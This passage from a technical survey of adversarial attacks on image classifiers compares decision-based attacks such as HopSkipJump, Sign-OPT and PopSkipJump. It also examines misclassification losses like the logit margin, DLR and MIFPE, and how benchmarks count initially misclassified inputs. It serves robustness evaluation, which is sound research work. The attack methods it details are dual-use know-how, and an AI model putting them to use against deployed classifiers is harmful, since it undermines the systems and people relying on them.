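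### When one of the inputs is on the wrong side

Now suppose that the original is (2, 2), where the margin is already 4, and the attacker bisects from (3, 4) as before. The first three midpoints are (2.5, 3), (2.25, 2.5) and (2.125, 2.25), with margins of 9.5, 6.75 and 5.375. Every midpoint is adversarial, so each one replaces the adversarial end, and the search converges to the original. After ten queries, the distance between them has fallen from 2.24 to 0.002.

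The next stage fails too. The boundary is 0.8 away from (2, 2), so every probe shorter than that succeeds. The signs are then all the same, so subtracting their average turns each one into zero and leaves no direction to follow.

A curved boundary could make the result more misleading, because the segment between two misclassified inputs may pass through the correctly classified region. If a midpoint falls there, the bisection ends at a boundary crossing and returns a positive distance for an input that needed no change.

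The opposite mistake is to start from an input that doesn't meet the goal. Suppose the original is at (0, 0) and the supposed adversarial input is at (1, 1), where the margin is −3, and no midpoint meets the goal. The search then converges to (1, 1) and returns it as adversarial because it never queries that point.

In targeted runs, Holistic AI's public implementation, *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*, returns the original input unchanged if the model already assigns it to the target class. This is correct because the smallest perturbation needed is zero. However, the function also returns the original unchanged when it cannot find an initial adversarial input. By default, it looks for one by drawing up to 100 random images, which may all miss the target class. An unchanged output can therefore mean either that the original already met the goal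 or that the attack failed, and the evaluator can tell which by checking the model's label for it.

In untargeted runs, the same code uses the model's own prediction as the reference label, even if the user supplies true labels. The original therefore always starts on the correct side of the decision boundary, but an evaluator who wants to count new errors has to filter out originals that the model misclassified.

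### Searching over directions instead

Cheng and colleagues use the signs to compute g(θ), the distance at which a search along direction θ first meets the goal. This distance usually changes smoothly with θ, and the attacker looks for the direction that minimizes it.

To compute g for the first time, the attacker moves along the direction in equal steps until the predicted label meets the goal, then bisects the last step. Starting in the direction of a known input from another class limits how far this search has to go. Later evaluations start from the previous distance, since small changes in direction usually change g only slightly.

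In the linear example, g is 3.33 along the a axis. Turning the direction 10 degrees towards the b axis lowers g to 2.74, so the attacker keeps turning that way. In high dimensions, Cheng and colleagues try 20 random changes of direction per step and average the resulting slopes. They prove that this method approaches a stationary point if g is smooth enough.

For each trial direction, the attacker measures the distance g instead of a single sign, but this takes several queries. Sign-OPT, a later version, estimates only whether g rises or falls, which can take just one query at the old distance along the new direction. If the point there is adversarial, g has fallen or stayed the same.

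### What the early comparisons found

In Cheng and colleagues' own untargeted tests on ImageNet, their attack reached a mean L2 distance of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 after about 123,000 for Boundary Attack and 1.94 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box penalty attack.

Chen and colleagues compared all three label-only attacks at much lower budgets. The table shows the attacks' median L2 distances for a ResNet-50 on 100 correctly classified ImageNet images.

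| Goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | Direction search | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| Untargeted | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| Targeted | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump had the smallest median at every query budget here and on the three other data sets tested. The order of the other two attacks changes with the number of queries, so a comparison at a single budget can be misleading.

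The distances are far larger for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the stricter goal and to starting the search from an arbitrary image of the target class, which may lead it to a poor local minimum. Even after 25,000 queries, their targeted attack on ImageNet did not match white-box attacks.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Because a label-only search starts from an input that already meets the goal, its success rate means little without a limit on the perturbation. *MixedTruth* (2026) gives an extreme example from a synthetic-audio detector. Targeted HopSkipJump reached the target class for nearly every recording within 100 queries, but only 0.13% of the results met the study's validity constraints, which include preserving the words and the speaker's identity. That share rose to 9.75% after 5,000 queries.

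HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT remain common baselines, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) describes both as competitive benchmarks. Among newer attacks, *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) considered CGBA and CGBA-H, its variant for targeted attacks, the state of the art. CGBA searches along a semicircle between the original input and the current boundary point, so it never tries a point farther from the original than that boundary point.

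*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these attacks with its own, LGC, which searches in an autoencoder's compressed representation and adds the resulting change to the original image. The table gives median L2 distances on ImageNet after 10,000 queries. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Attack | ResNet-50, untargeted | ResNet-50, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
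|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3.41 | 18.18 | 3.75 | 9.36 |
| Sign-OPT | 3.10 | 41.11 | 3.43 | 23.60 |
| CGBA | 5.32 | 74.10 | 1.40 | 8.29 |
| CGBA-H | 5.79 | 50.85 | 1.48 | 8.46 |
| LGC | 1.77 | 11.16 | 2.88 | 5.63 |

CGBA was the best untargeted attack on the ViT and by far the worst targeted attack on the ResNet-50, so no single ranking fits both models. LGC's targeted results need some caution because the method can rely on gradients that a label-only attacker cannot get from the attacked model. When LGC's initial input falls outside the target class, Khine and colleagues adjust it with up to 50 steps of Adam on a cross-entropy loss.

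Distances from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack. After 5,000 queries in untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median distance was 2.30 in Chen and colleagues' tests and 5.84 in Khine and colleagues' tests, which used different images.

Yuan and colleagues focus on finding the first adversarial point. Their attack, GuidedRay, follows RayS, an earlier method that changes every pixel by the same amount and searches only over whether each pixel goes up or down. This restriction suits the L∞ norm but makes targeted attacks harder to start. HopSkipJump can start at a known image of the target class, whereas GuidedRay keeps only the direction of each pixel's change towards that image, so the point it reaches may lie outside the target class. On ImageNet, only about 10% of the directions derived from target-class images reached the target class at one or more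 of the distances tested, compared with 0.5% of those derived from images of other classes.

GuidedRay therefore makes many copies of the target-class image by rotating, cropping or recolouring it, and uses one query on each resulting direction. The next table shows success rates within 5,000 queries, with the L∞ budget in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted (0.01) | CIFAR-10, targeted (0.03) | ImageNet, untargeted (0.03) | ImageNet, targeted (0.2) |
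|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 39.7% | 51.8% | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| RayS | 54.1% | 38.9% | 93.4% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 56.6% | 81.0% | 93.9% | 40.2% |

The targeted attacks had larger budgets, so the results for the two goals are not directly comparable. Still, the RayS results show how much success depends on finding a starting direction. RayS succeeded on most ImageNet images when any wrong class counted, but in a separate test it found no starting direction for any of 1,000 targeted attacks, even with 10,000 queries each. GuidedRay found a starting direction in 42% of cases, close to its final success rate of 40.2%, which suggests that most of its failures on ImageNet happened before it had a perturbation to reduce. Giving it 30 target-class images instead of one raised the success rate to 77.4%.

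### When the label itself is random

Bisection relies on every label being right. Some classifiers give different labels to the same input, for example because a defence randomly crops each image before classifying it. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts HopSkipJump to such classifiers.

A single wrong label can make a bisection end at the wrong point. In the search from (3, 4) to (0, 0), if the first query wrongly returns failure at (1.5, 2), the attacker discards the half that contains the boundary, and the search ends at (1.5, 2), at distance 2.5 instead of 2. If the first label is right but the second query wrongly returns success at (0.75, 1), the search ends there, and the point isn't adversarial. Bisecting an MNIST image takes 15 queries at HopSkipJump's tolerance, so if 5% of labels are wrong, more than half of all bisections contain at least one error.

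Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the effect of noisy predicted labels on MNIST. HopSkipJump's median perturbation, on their scale, was 0.006 without noise, 0.022 when 5% of the labels were randomly changed, and 0.036 when 10% were. Sending each query three times and taking the majority label reduced the last two figures to 0.007 and 0.013, but took more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump, whose median perturbation stayed at 0.006 at both noise levels.

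PopSkipJump assumes that the probability of getting the original class back follows an S-shaped curve along the segment between the two inputs. The curve's centre, steepness and background rate of wrong labels are unknown. The attacker starts with a range of possible values for each, then repeatedly queries the point expected to reveal most about them and updates the probabilities of those values after each answer. The search stops when further queries would outnumber the queries they save in the next stage, where the attacker estimates the boundary's normal.

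The estimated noise then determines how many probes that stage needs to be as accurate as HopSkipJump is without noise. If 5% of labels are wrong on both sides of a sharp boundary, the formula requires about 23% more probes. Averaging many signs is therefore much more robust to noise than bisection, since one wrong probe changes the average only slightly.

Random labels also make the starting condition uncertain. Suppose the model returns the reference label for the original input 60% of the time. Then 40% of queries succeed with no perturbation, and an evaluator cannot tell from one query which side the original is on. Even the majority of three answers is wrong about 35% of the time. The evaluator has to repeat the query enough times to estimate the probability of the reference label, and decide what probability counts as being on the correct side.

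PopSkipJump places the boundary where the original class has a probability of one half. With more than two classes, this can differ from the point where the margin is zero. Suppose the original class is cat, and the model returns cat for 45% of queries, dog for 30% and fox for 25%. The margin is still negative because cat is the most likely label, but an untargeted attack succeeds on 55% of queries.

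## Experiments that change only the loss

In an early experiment on 1,000 MNIST instances, Carlini and Wagner changed only the loss, and their results led many later attackers to use the logit margin.

### Seven objectives on MNIST

Every run was a targeted attack that used Adam to minimise L2 distance plus c times one of seven objectives, with a search for the best weight c. Five objectives use probabilities and two use logits. In the table, "smoothed" means log(1 + e^x) replaces the sharp corner where clipping begins. Each entry gives the mean distance of the successful attacks, followed by the success rate, for runs that used the tanh substitution to keep pixels in range.

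| Objective | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, cross-entropy of the target | 2.46, 100% | 4.35, 100% | 7.76, 100% |
| f2, probability margin | 4.55, 80% | 3.22, 44% | 2.93, 18% |
| f3, smoothed probability margin | 4.54, 77% | 3.47, 44% | 3.09, 17% |
| f4, 0.5 − p_t | 5.01, 86% | 4.03, 55% | 3.55, 24% |
| f5, a logarithm of p_t | 1.97, 100% | 3.58, 100% | 6.42, 100% |
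| f6, logit margin | 1.94, 100% | 3.47, 100% | 6.03, 100% |
| f7, smoothed logit margin | 1.96, 100% | 3.53, 100% | 6.20, 100% |

For random targets, the probability margin's mean distance of 3.22 covers only the 44% of attacks that succeeded, so it doesn't show that the probability margin is better than the logit margin, whose mean is 3.47. The probability margin's mean falls from 4.55 to 2.93 as the targets get harder, probably because the attack then succeeds only on the images closest to the target class. When Carlini and Wagner clipped the pixels after each step instead of using the tanh substitution, the probability margin succeeded on 74% of random targets, with a mean distance of 15.06. The logit margin's mean barely changed, at 3.41.

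Cross-entropy always succeeded, but for random targets its perturbations were 25% larger than those from the logit margin. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer, but this is true only among the four objectives that never failed. They report the same ranking of objectives on CIFAR-10.

Anyone who wants to repeat the test has to correct some of the formulas. The printed f5 takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive because p_t is at most 1. An obvious repair is −log(2p_t), but this has the same gradient as the target's cross-entropy because the two differ only by a constant. Unless the code also clipped the loss at zero, the repaired f5 should have performed like f1 rather than nearly matching the logit margin. The printed f1 has the wrong sign, since minimising it would push the input away from the target. As shown earlier, f4 requires a target probability of one half,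 which is sufficient but not necessary for the target to be the predicted class.

### Why probability gradients defeat a fixed weight

Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to an adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on 1,000 images from each of two data sets. The target class's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the original image and steep near the decision boundary.

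The slope of the target's probability p_t with respect to its logit z_t is p_t × (1 − p_t). If the target trails by 14 logits in a two-class model, the slope is about 0.0000008. At the boundary it is 0.25, about 300,000 times as steep. The penalty weight c therefore has to be huge to move the input at all, but once the slope increases, the same weight makes the distance term negligible. Carlini and Wagner measured average gradients of about 2^−20 near the original images and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial examples. For f4, the average c found by the search was a million.

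In the linear example from earlier sections, U = 3a + 4b − 10, the probability margin needs a much larger weight c than the logit margin. With the logit margin, c = 0.8 was enough to bring the input from (0, 0) to the boundary. With the probability margin, gradient descent stalls near the start unless c exceeds about 324. At that weight, a plain gradient step with a step size of 0.01 is about 8 long just before the boundary, although the boundary is only 2 from the original input.

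The paper gives this explanation for f4 and f1 but mixes up their labels partway through. It doesn't mention the probability margin, but the same reasoning applies because the gradient of that margin is also a difference between two probability gradients. The explanation fits cross-entropy poorly. The slope of −log p_t with respect to z_t is −(1 − p_t), which is close to −1 when the target is unlikely, so cross-entropy gives a strong gradient from the start. This may be why cross-entropy never failed in the test.

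### Logits that are too large for cross-entropy

An untargeted attacker who maximises the cross-entropy of the reference label has the opposite problem, because its gradient shrinks when the classifier is confident. The gradient is a weighted sum over the wrong classes,

gradient of cross-entropy = sum over k ≠ y of p_k × (gradient of z_k − z_y)

In the original cat photograph, the weights are 0.17 for dog, 0.04 for fox and 0.005 for car. If all the logits were 100 times larger, the cat logit would exceed the dog logit by 150, and dog's weight would be about 10^−65. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the attack gets no gradient and the image does not change.

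In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu calculated that the gradient vanishes once the top class's lead exceeds about 16.6 in half precision, 103.3 in single precision and 744.4 in double precision. They then measured this lead on three defended CIFAR-10 networks. It stayed below 1 on one network and below about 10 on another, but reached the thousands on the third, which was trained with a method called Neural level sets.

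That third network classified 81.3% of unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.1% under a 100-step attack with cross-entropy, but 40.1% when the same attack used the logit margin. The cross-entropy attack therefore made the network look much more robust than it was.

Croce and Hein designed DLR to ignore the scale of the logits, and it avoids this failure too. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, write that DLR outperforms an earlier L∞ attack built on the plain logit margin. Yu and Xu, however, found that the plain logit margin left a lower robust accuracy than DLR on 39 of 40 defended models. They ran each loss for 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), with the same momentum and step lengths. On the Neural level sets network, DLR left a robust accuracy of 45.1%, five points more than the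 logit margin.

The reason may lie in the update rule of L∞ attacks, which usually changes every pixel by the same amount at each step and uses only the sign of the gradient. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant multiplies the gradient of the logit margin by that constant but doesn't change its sign, so constant rescaling doesn't affect these attacks when they use the plain margin. DLR's denominator therefore gives no extra protection against rescaling, but it does let the loss rise without the runner-up's logit getting any closer to that of y.

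In Yu and Xu's tests, cross-entropy beat the logit margin on 3 of 19 CIFAR-10 models under L∞, 4 of 7 under L2, and 5 of 7 MNIST models.

### Does rounding error explain the rest?

Most defended networks have leads far below 103, yet cross-entropy still overestimates the robustness of many of them. Yu and Xu blame rounding. A gradient that doesn't vanish still carries a small relative error, which they found to be lowest when the top class leads by about 1 and to grow on either side. Their remedy rescales the logits before computing cross-entropy:

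scaled logits = T × z / (s_1 − s_2)

Here s_1 and s_2 are the two highest logits, and the attack treats their difference as a constant when it computes the gradient. With T = 1, the highest logit after scaling is always 1 above the second highest. The loss is called MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". For the cat photograph, it divides every logit by 1.5. If the logits were 100 times larger, it would divide them by 150 and get the same result.

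On all 40 models, MIFPE reduced robust accuracy more than cross-entropy, the logit margin or DLR did. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, whose leads are below 10, MIFPE reduced it to 53.2%, compared with 55.2% for cross-entropy and 53.9% for the logit margin.

But rounding probably did not cause that two-point gain. Yu and Xu repeated the attack on the TRADES network in half, single and double precision. Rounding errors are hundreds of millions of times smaller in double precision than in single, but the measured robustness stayed almost the same. When they held the top class's lead at various values, the attack's strength also varied with that lead in a similar way at all three precisions. They conclude that more precision is not a practical fix. The result also suggests that rounding was not the main problem on this network.

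Rescaling changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. In the cat photograph, it raises fox's weight from 0.04 to 0.09. Close to the boundary, it lowers fox's weight instead. If cat leads dog by 0.1 and fox by 2, MIFPE multiplies the logits by 10, so fox trails cat by 20 and its weight almost disappears. Several classes influence the attack early on, and the strongest wrong class dominates near the end. This would explain why, in the examples Yu and Xu plotted, the cross-entropy attack quickly brought the margin near zero and then stalled, while MIFPE crossed zero.

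They also varied the number of logits that contribute to the gradient and found that attacks with more logits were stronger. But they removed logits by scaling the logits until some probabilities underflowed, so the scale changed along with the number of contributing logits.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replace the fixed T = 1 with a value recomputed at every step. They bound the relative error by dividing a maximum rounding error by the size of the useful part of the gradient, then choose the T that makes the useful part largest. For an untargeted attack that hasn't yet succeeded, this means maximising

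T / (s_1 − s_2) × (1 − probability of the top class after scaling)

They derive separate expressions for untargeted attacks that have already succeeded and for targeted attacks before and after success. Their formula for the best T contains quantities that depend on T, so an attacker has to solve it numerically. With two classes, the best T is about 1.28. For the cat photograph it is about 1.08, and using T = 1 instead reduces the expression by less than half a percent.

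The gains were correspondingly small. On the CIFAR-10 networks under L∞, the new T-MIFPE lowered measured robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with MIFPE, and on both ImageNet networks it did slightly worse. Only MIFPE and T-MIFPE can be compared fairly. The 2025 paper switched to a different step-length schedule, but its figures for cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR match the 2023 figures to two decimals for the models in both papers, so Yu and colleagues probably reused the earlier results.

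### When one half of the margin dominates

The gradient of the logit margin can steer an attack in the wrong direction even without numerical problems. It is the sum of two parts, one that raises the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class and one that lowers the logit of the true class y. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied the case where the two parts point in opposite directions and the larger one misleads the attack.

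In an example from Ma and colleagues, a classifier has one input value and two classes, and the attacker can move the input from 0 to anywhere between −2 and 2. Moving right from 0 lowers the correct class's logit by 3 per unit and the wrong class's logit by 1 per unit. The margin therefore rises by 2 per unit, so an attacker maximizing the margin moves right and ends up at 2, where the classifier is still correct. The attack would have succeeded at −2, and an attacker who only tried to raise the wrong class's logit would have moved left.

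For images, Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance over all pixels where the two parts of the margin's gradient have opposite signs. They add up the size of the net gradient over the pixels where the wrong-class part is larger in size, do the same for the pixels where the y part is larger, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. If the two parts are +1 and −3 at one pixel and +2 and −1 at another, the net gradients are −2 and +1, and the ratio is 2.

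They computed this ratio on 1,000 test images for one ordinary and five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and ran 20-step attacks on the adversarially trained ones. On the network with standard adversarial training, which had a low ratio, attacking the full margin worked better than attacking either of its logits alone. On the other four, attacking only the wrong-class logit succeeded more often than attacking the full margin. Cross-entropy performed about as well as lowering z_y alone, so the z_y term seems to dominate it.

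Ma and colleagues name label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, as one of the main causes of the imbalance. Their remedy, Margin Decomposition, uses one part of the margin for the first steps of a run and the full margin for the rest, and switches parts at each restart. It lowered the measured robustness of six of 17 defended models by more than two points compared with the best single attack they had tried before.

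They acknowledge that the ratio doesn't predict how much an ordinary attack overestimates robustness. In practice, they call a model susceptible when its measured robustness is substantially lower under Margin Decomposition than under PGD. Susceptibility is therefore a comparison of two attacks, and Margin Decomposition also includes a staged schedule. The test of the separate parts under the same 20-step attack is better evidence for the mechanism.

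### One run per wrong class

An untargeted attack on U moves the input toward the wrong class with the highest logit, which may not be the easiest one to reach. The leading wrong class can also change during the run. If it changes from dog to fox in the cat photograph, the earlier steps toward dog may have made fox harder to reach.

Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack avoids both problems because a run aimed at fox keeps moving towards fox even while dog scores higher. Sriramanan and colleagues object that the attack scales poorly with the number of classes.

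They instead try to find a good direction within a single untargeted run. Their attack, GAMA, maximises

(largest p_k with k ≠ y) − p_y + λ × (squared L2 distance between the new and original probabilities)

The last term rewards any change in the output, and λ falls linearly to zero, leaving only the probability margin at the end. The term's gradient gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already changed the most. Between the original cat photograph and version A, cat fell by 0.38, dog rose by 0.31, fox rose by 0.07 and car hardly changed, so the term keeps lowering cat and raising dog. At the original photograph, these changes are all zero, so its gradient is also zero. The attack instead starts from random noise at the edge of the budget.

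In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented in April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity made a simpler change to APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack. APGD adjusts its own step length and computes an initial gradient before the main loop. They use cross-entropy for this initial phase and DLR for everything after it.

A second variant starts with a few steps that push the input away from an unlikely class, the one the model ranks tenth. Once the tenth-ranked class stops changing for most images, the attack continues with DLR. The loss in these extra steps also rewards a higher logit for the true class, so they can help only by giving the attack a better starting point.

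The table shows robust accuracy under an L∞ budget of 8/255 for one network architecture on four data sets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The last column gives the running times of the second variant and the targeted runs.

| Data set | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | With extra steps | Targeted runs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% | 275 and 1,938 |
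| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% | 215 and 1,241 |
| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% | 742 and 4,965 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% | 648 and 3,294 |

On all 12 models tested, the second variant came closer to the targeted runs than plain DLR did, but a gap of 0.01 to 0.70 points remained. The order of the losses also matters. Starting with DLR and continuing with cross-entropy was weaker than DLR alone on all eight models where Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried it.

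Extra restarts didn't make up for the lack of chosen targets on the four of the 12 models that came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. Al-Najjar and Jelasity used five restarts on these models because targeted attacks might win simply by using more runs. The targeted runs then took only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the untargeted attacks, but plain DLR still left robust accuracy 0.35 to 1.33 points higher than the targeted runs did.

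### The probability margin returns

The probability margin did badly in Carlini and Wagner's test, but Xie, Zheng and colleagues found it stronger than the logit margin in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024). They tested 29 of the top models on RobustBench, using untargeted L∞ attacks with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. The next table gives the average robust accuracy under PGD for each data set, calculated from their per-model results.

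| Loss | CIFAR-10, 10 models | CIFAR-100, 8 models | ImageNet, 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.5% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| DLR | 68.6% | 38.4% | 56.3% |
| Logit margin | 68.6% | 38.2% | 55.6% |
| Probability margin | 68.3% | 37.7% | 54.3% |
| MIFPE | 67.7% | 37.1% | 54.2% |

The probability margin beat the first three losses on every model. Xie and colleagues explain the gain by splitting its gradient into two parts:

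gradient of (p_max − p_y) = p_max × (gradient of log p_max) + p_y × (gradient of −log p_y)

where p_max is the highest probability among the wrong classes. The logit margin is the sum of the same two logarithms without the weights. In the original cat photograph, the probability margin gives a weight of 0.78 to making cat less likely and 0.17 to making dog more likely. The weights become equal when the two classes tie.

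These weights affect the direction of a step only when there are at least three classes. With two classes, cross-entropy, the logit margin and the probability margin all rise whenever U rises, so their gradients have the same signs and PGD takes identical steps, unless a gradient underflows. The advantage of one loss over another in this kind of attack comes from how it treats the remaining classes. This is consistent with the gain being larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-10.

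The results from 2016 and 2024 come from very different tests:

| | Carlini and Wagner | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | targeted | untargeted |
| Problem | smallest L2 perturbation, weighted by c | any perturbation within an L∞ budget |
| Models | ordinary networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 29 adversarially trained networks |
| Optimiser | Adam, 10,000 steps for each of 20 weights | 100 steps using the gradient's sign |
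| Probability margin against logit margin | 44% success against 100% | lower robust accuracy on all 29 models |

These results are compatible. In the older test, the distance penalty could outweigh a tiny gradient from the misclassification loss, and no single value of the weight c balanced the two throughout the run. A fixed-budget attack has no distance penalty, so it doesn't need c. If it also uses only the gradient's sign, a gradient of one millionth moves the input as far as a gradient of one half.

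The change of optimiser alone doesn't explain the reversal. When Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with Adam, still with a fixed budget, the probability margin again beat cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on all six models. Its lead over the logit margin was at most 0.13 points on the three CIFAR-10 models and around one point on the three ImageNet models.

With a fixed budget, the probability margin still works when gradients are small, but not when they underflow to zero. Yu and Xu ran GAMA, which ends with a probability margin, on the Neural level sets network, whose logits are enormous. The network kept 79.7% robust accuracy, about the same as under cross-entropy and almost twice the 40.1% under the logit margin. The comparison doesn't isolate the loss, because GAMA also has an extra term and its own starting noise. However, every part of GAMA's objective uses probabilities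 and loses its gradient when they saturate. Xie and colleagues didn't include a network with such large logits.

Xie and colleagues' complete method, the Probability Margin Attack, puts the new loss into the Margin Decomposition schedule. The first 25 of its 100 steps use one term of the probability margin, and the rest use the full margin. When the logit margin replaced the probability margin in the same schedule, robust accuracy was higher on all 29 models, by up to 0.55 points. They also tried weights from 0.5 to 1.5 on p_max and found little change, so the result doesn't depend on a finely tuned weight.

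On the ten CIFAR-10 models, they then added one more attack at a time to the Probability Margin Attack. APGD aimed at nine targets in turn lowered robust accuracy the most on every model, by 0.05 to 0.52 points. It could take up to 900 steps, compared with 100 for most alternatives, so some of its benefit may come from the extra computation.

### Rankings that change with the test

When both losses were used with PGD, MIFPE was stronger than the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models that Xie and colleagues tested. The exception was an ImageNet classifier that mixes the outputs of several models, where accuracy was 62.5% under MIFPE and 59.2% under the probability margin. The Probability Margin Attack beat MIFPE on all 29 models, but it also used the two-stage schedule.

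With Adam, the order of these two losses depended on the data set. MIFPE still did better on the three CIFAR-10 models, but the probability margin did better on the three ImageNet models. For example, the sign-based attack on a vision transformer left 53.2% with MIFPE and 53.6% with the probability margin. The attack with Adam, which differed only in the optimiser and its settings, left 55.7% and 54.7%.

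The choice between DLR and the logit margin is also unsettled. Mura and colleagues found DLR the most successful loss in their tuned minimum-norm attacks. Yu and Xu compared the two losses using PGD with a fixed budget, as did Xie and colleagues, and in both studies the logit margin beat DLR on nearly every model. DLR's insensitivity to the scale of the logits may be more useful in minimum-norm attacks, where the size of the gradient can affect step lengths and distance estimates.

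These rankings therefore apply only to the optimisers, budgets and models tested, and no loss was best throughout, which averages can hide. On the ImageNet models, average accuracy under attack was slightly lower with DLR than with cross-entropy, but cross-entropy was the stronger loss on 8 of the 11. DLR's lower average comes mainly from the mixed classifier, where accuracy was 61.1% under DLR and 67.6% under cross-entropy.

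A very small difference between losses can't establish a ranking without repeated runs. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a gap of 0.04 percentage points is four images. Yu and colleagues fixed a single random seed for all their 2025 tests, which makes the runs reproducible but doesn't show whether another seed would reverse a gap of that size.

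## Benchmark studies and which inputs they count

Attack results also depend on how the evaluator treats inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 inputs. The classifier labels 800 of them correctly, and an untargeted fixed-budget attack fools it on 300 of those 800. It still labels 500 inputs correctly, so its robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate, however, could be any of three figures:

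| Counted as successes | Counted as attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 new errors | 800 correctly classified inputs | 37.5% |
| 300 new errors | all 1,000 inputs | 30% |
| 300 new errors and 200 initial errors | all 1,000 inputs | 50% |

A program that returned every input unchanged would score 0% by the first two methods and 20% by the third.

### Linking the success rate to robust accuracy

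Let a be the clean accuracy, the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and s the success rate among those inputs. The attack leaves a share 1 − s of them correct, so

robust accuracy = a × (1 − s)

In the example, 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Readers can recover the success rate from the two accuracies alone as s = 1 − robust accuracy / a.

The two measures can rank classifiers differently. Suppose a second classifier has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 55%. It classifies more inputs correctly under attack than the first, but the attack succeeds on 42.1% of the inputs it originally classified correctly, compared with 37.5% for the first.

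Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the TRADES training method in 2019, split the errors under attack into the same two parts as Tao and colleagues' adversarial risk:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. In the example, the two add up to 20% + 30% = 50%. Boundary error excludes the 200 initial errors because some of them may also lie near the boundary and would otherwise be counted twice.

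An evaluator can measure natural error on a test set by running the classifier once. Boundary error is harder to measure because the attack may miss adversarial examples. The 30% is therefore a lower bound on the boundary error for these 1,000 inputs, and the measured robust accuracy of 50% is an upper bound on the true value.

The identity doesn't hold for targeted attacks, which can validly start from a misclassified input. Moving such an input to another wrong class leaves robust accuracy unchanged.

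### What zeros do to distances

In a minimum-norm evaluation, the 200 inputs misclassified before the attack have a distance of zero, as in Carlini and Wagner's best-case attack. If the mean distance for the 800 correctly classified inputs is 0.50, the mean for all 1,000 is 0.40.

Zeros lower the median too. Sorted by distance, the list of 1,000 inputs starts with 200 zeros, so its midpoint falls after the 300 smallest distances among the other 800. The overall median is therefore the 37.5th percentile for the correctly classified inputs. More generally, if e is the share of initial errors, the overall median falls at the quantile

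(0.5 − e) / (1 − e)

of the correctly classified inputs' distances. If the classifier is wrong on more than half of the inputs, the median is zero, however large the remaining distances are.

Failed attacks have the opposite effect if the evaluator treats their distances as infinite. The median stays finite if fewer than half of the attacks fail, but the mean becomes infinite. Averaging only the successful attacks keeps the mean finite but excludes the inputs that were hardest to attack. If the 300 new errors in the example have a mean distance of 0.30 and the evaluator includes the 200 zeros, the reported mean falls to 0.18, although the attack failed on half of the test set.

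### Keeping the unmodified input as a candidate

An attack on an input that the model already misclassifies can accidentally correct the error. In Robey and colleagues' example, the correct output has a higher cross-entropy than the wrong one, so an attacker who starts from the wrong output and maximises cross-entropy could end at the correct one. Tao and colleagues produce such corrections on purpose, with what they call hypocritical examples.

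If the attack corrects 20 of the 200 initial errors while fooling the classifier on the same 300 inputs, accuracy on the altered inputs is 52% instead of 50%. A weak attack that creates 10 new errors and corrects 20 old ones would raise accuracy from 80% to 81%.

The unmodified input lies within every perturbation budget, so an attacker who wants errors can always submit it unchanged. An evaluator should therefore include it among the candidates and count an input as robust only if the classifier labels every candidate correctly, which ensures that robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

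An evaluator has to check labels directly rather than rely on the point with the highest loss. The version of APGD in Croce and Hein's paper keeps the highest-loss point it has visited, including its starting point. But the attack may start from a random point near the original, and the classifier may still label the highest-loss point correctly.

### How four tools treat initial errors

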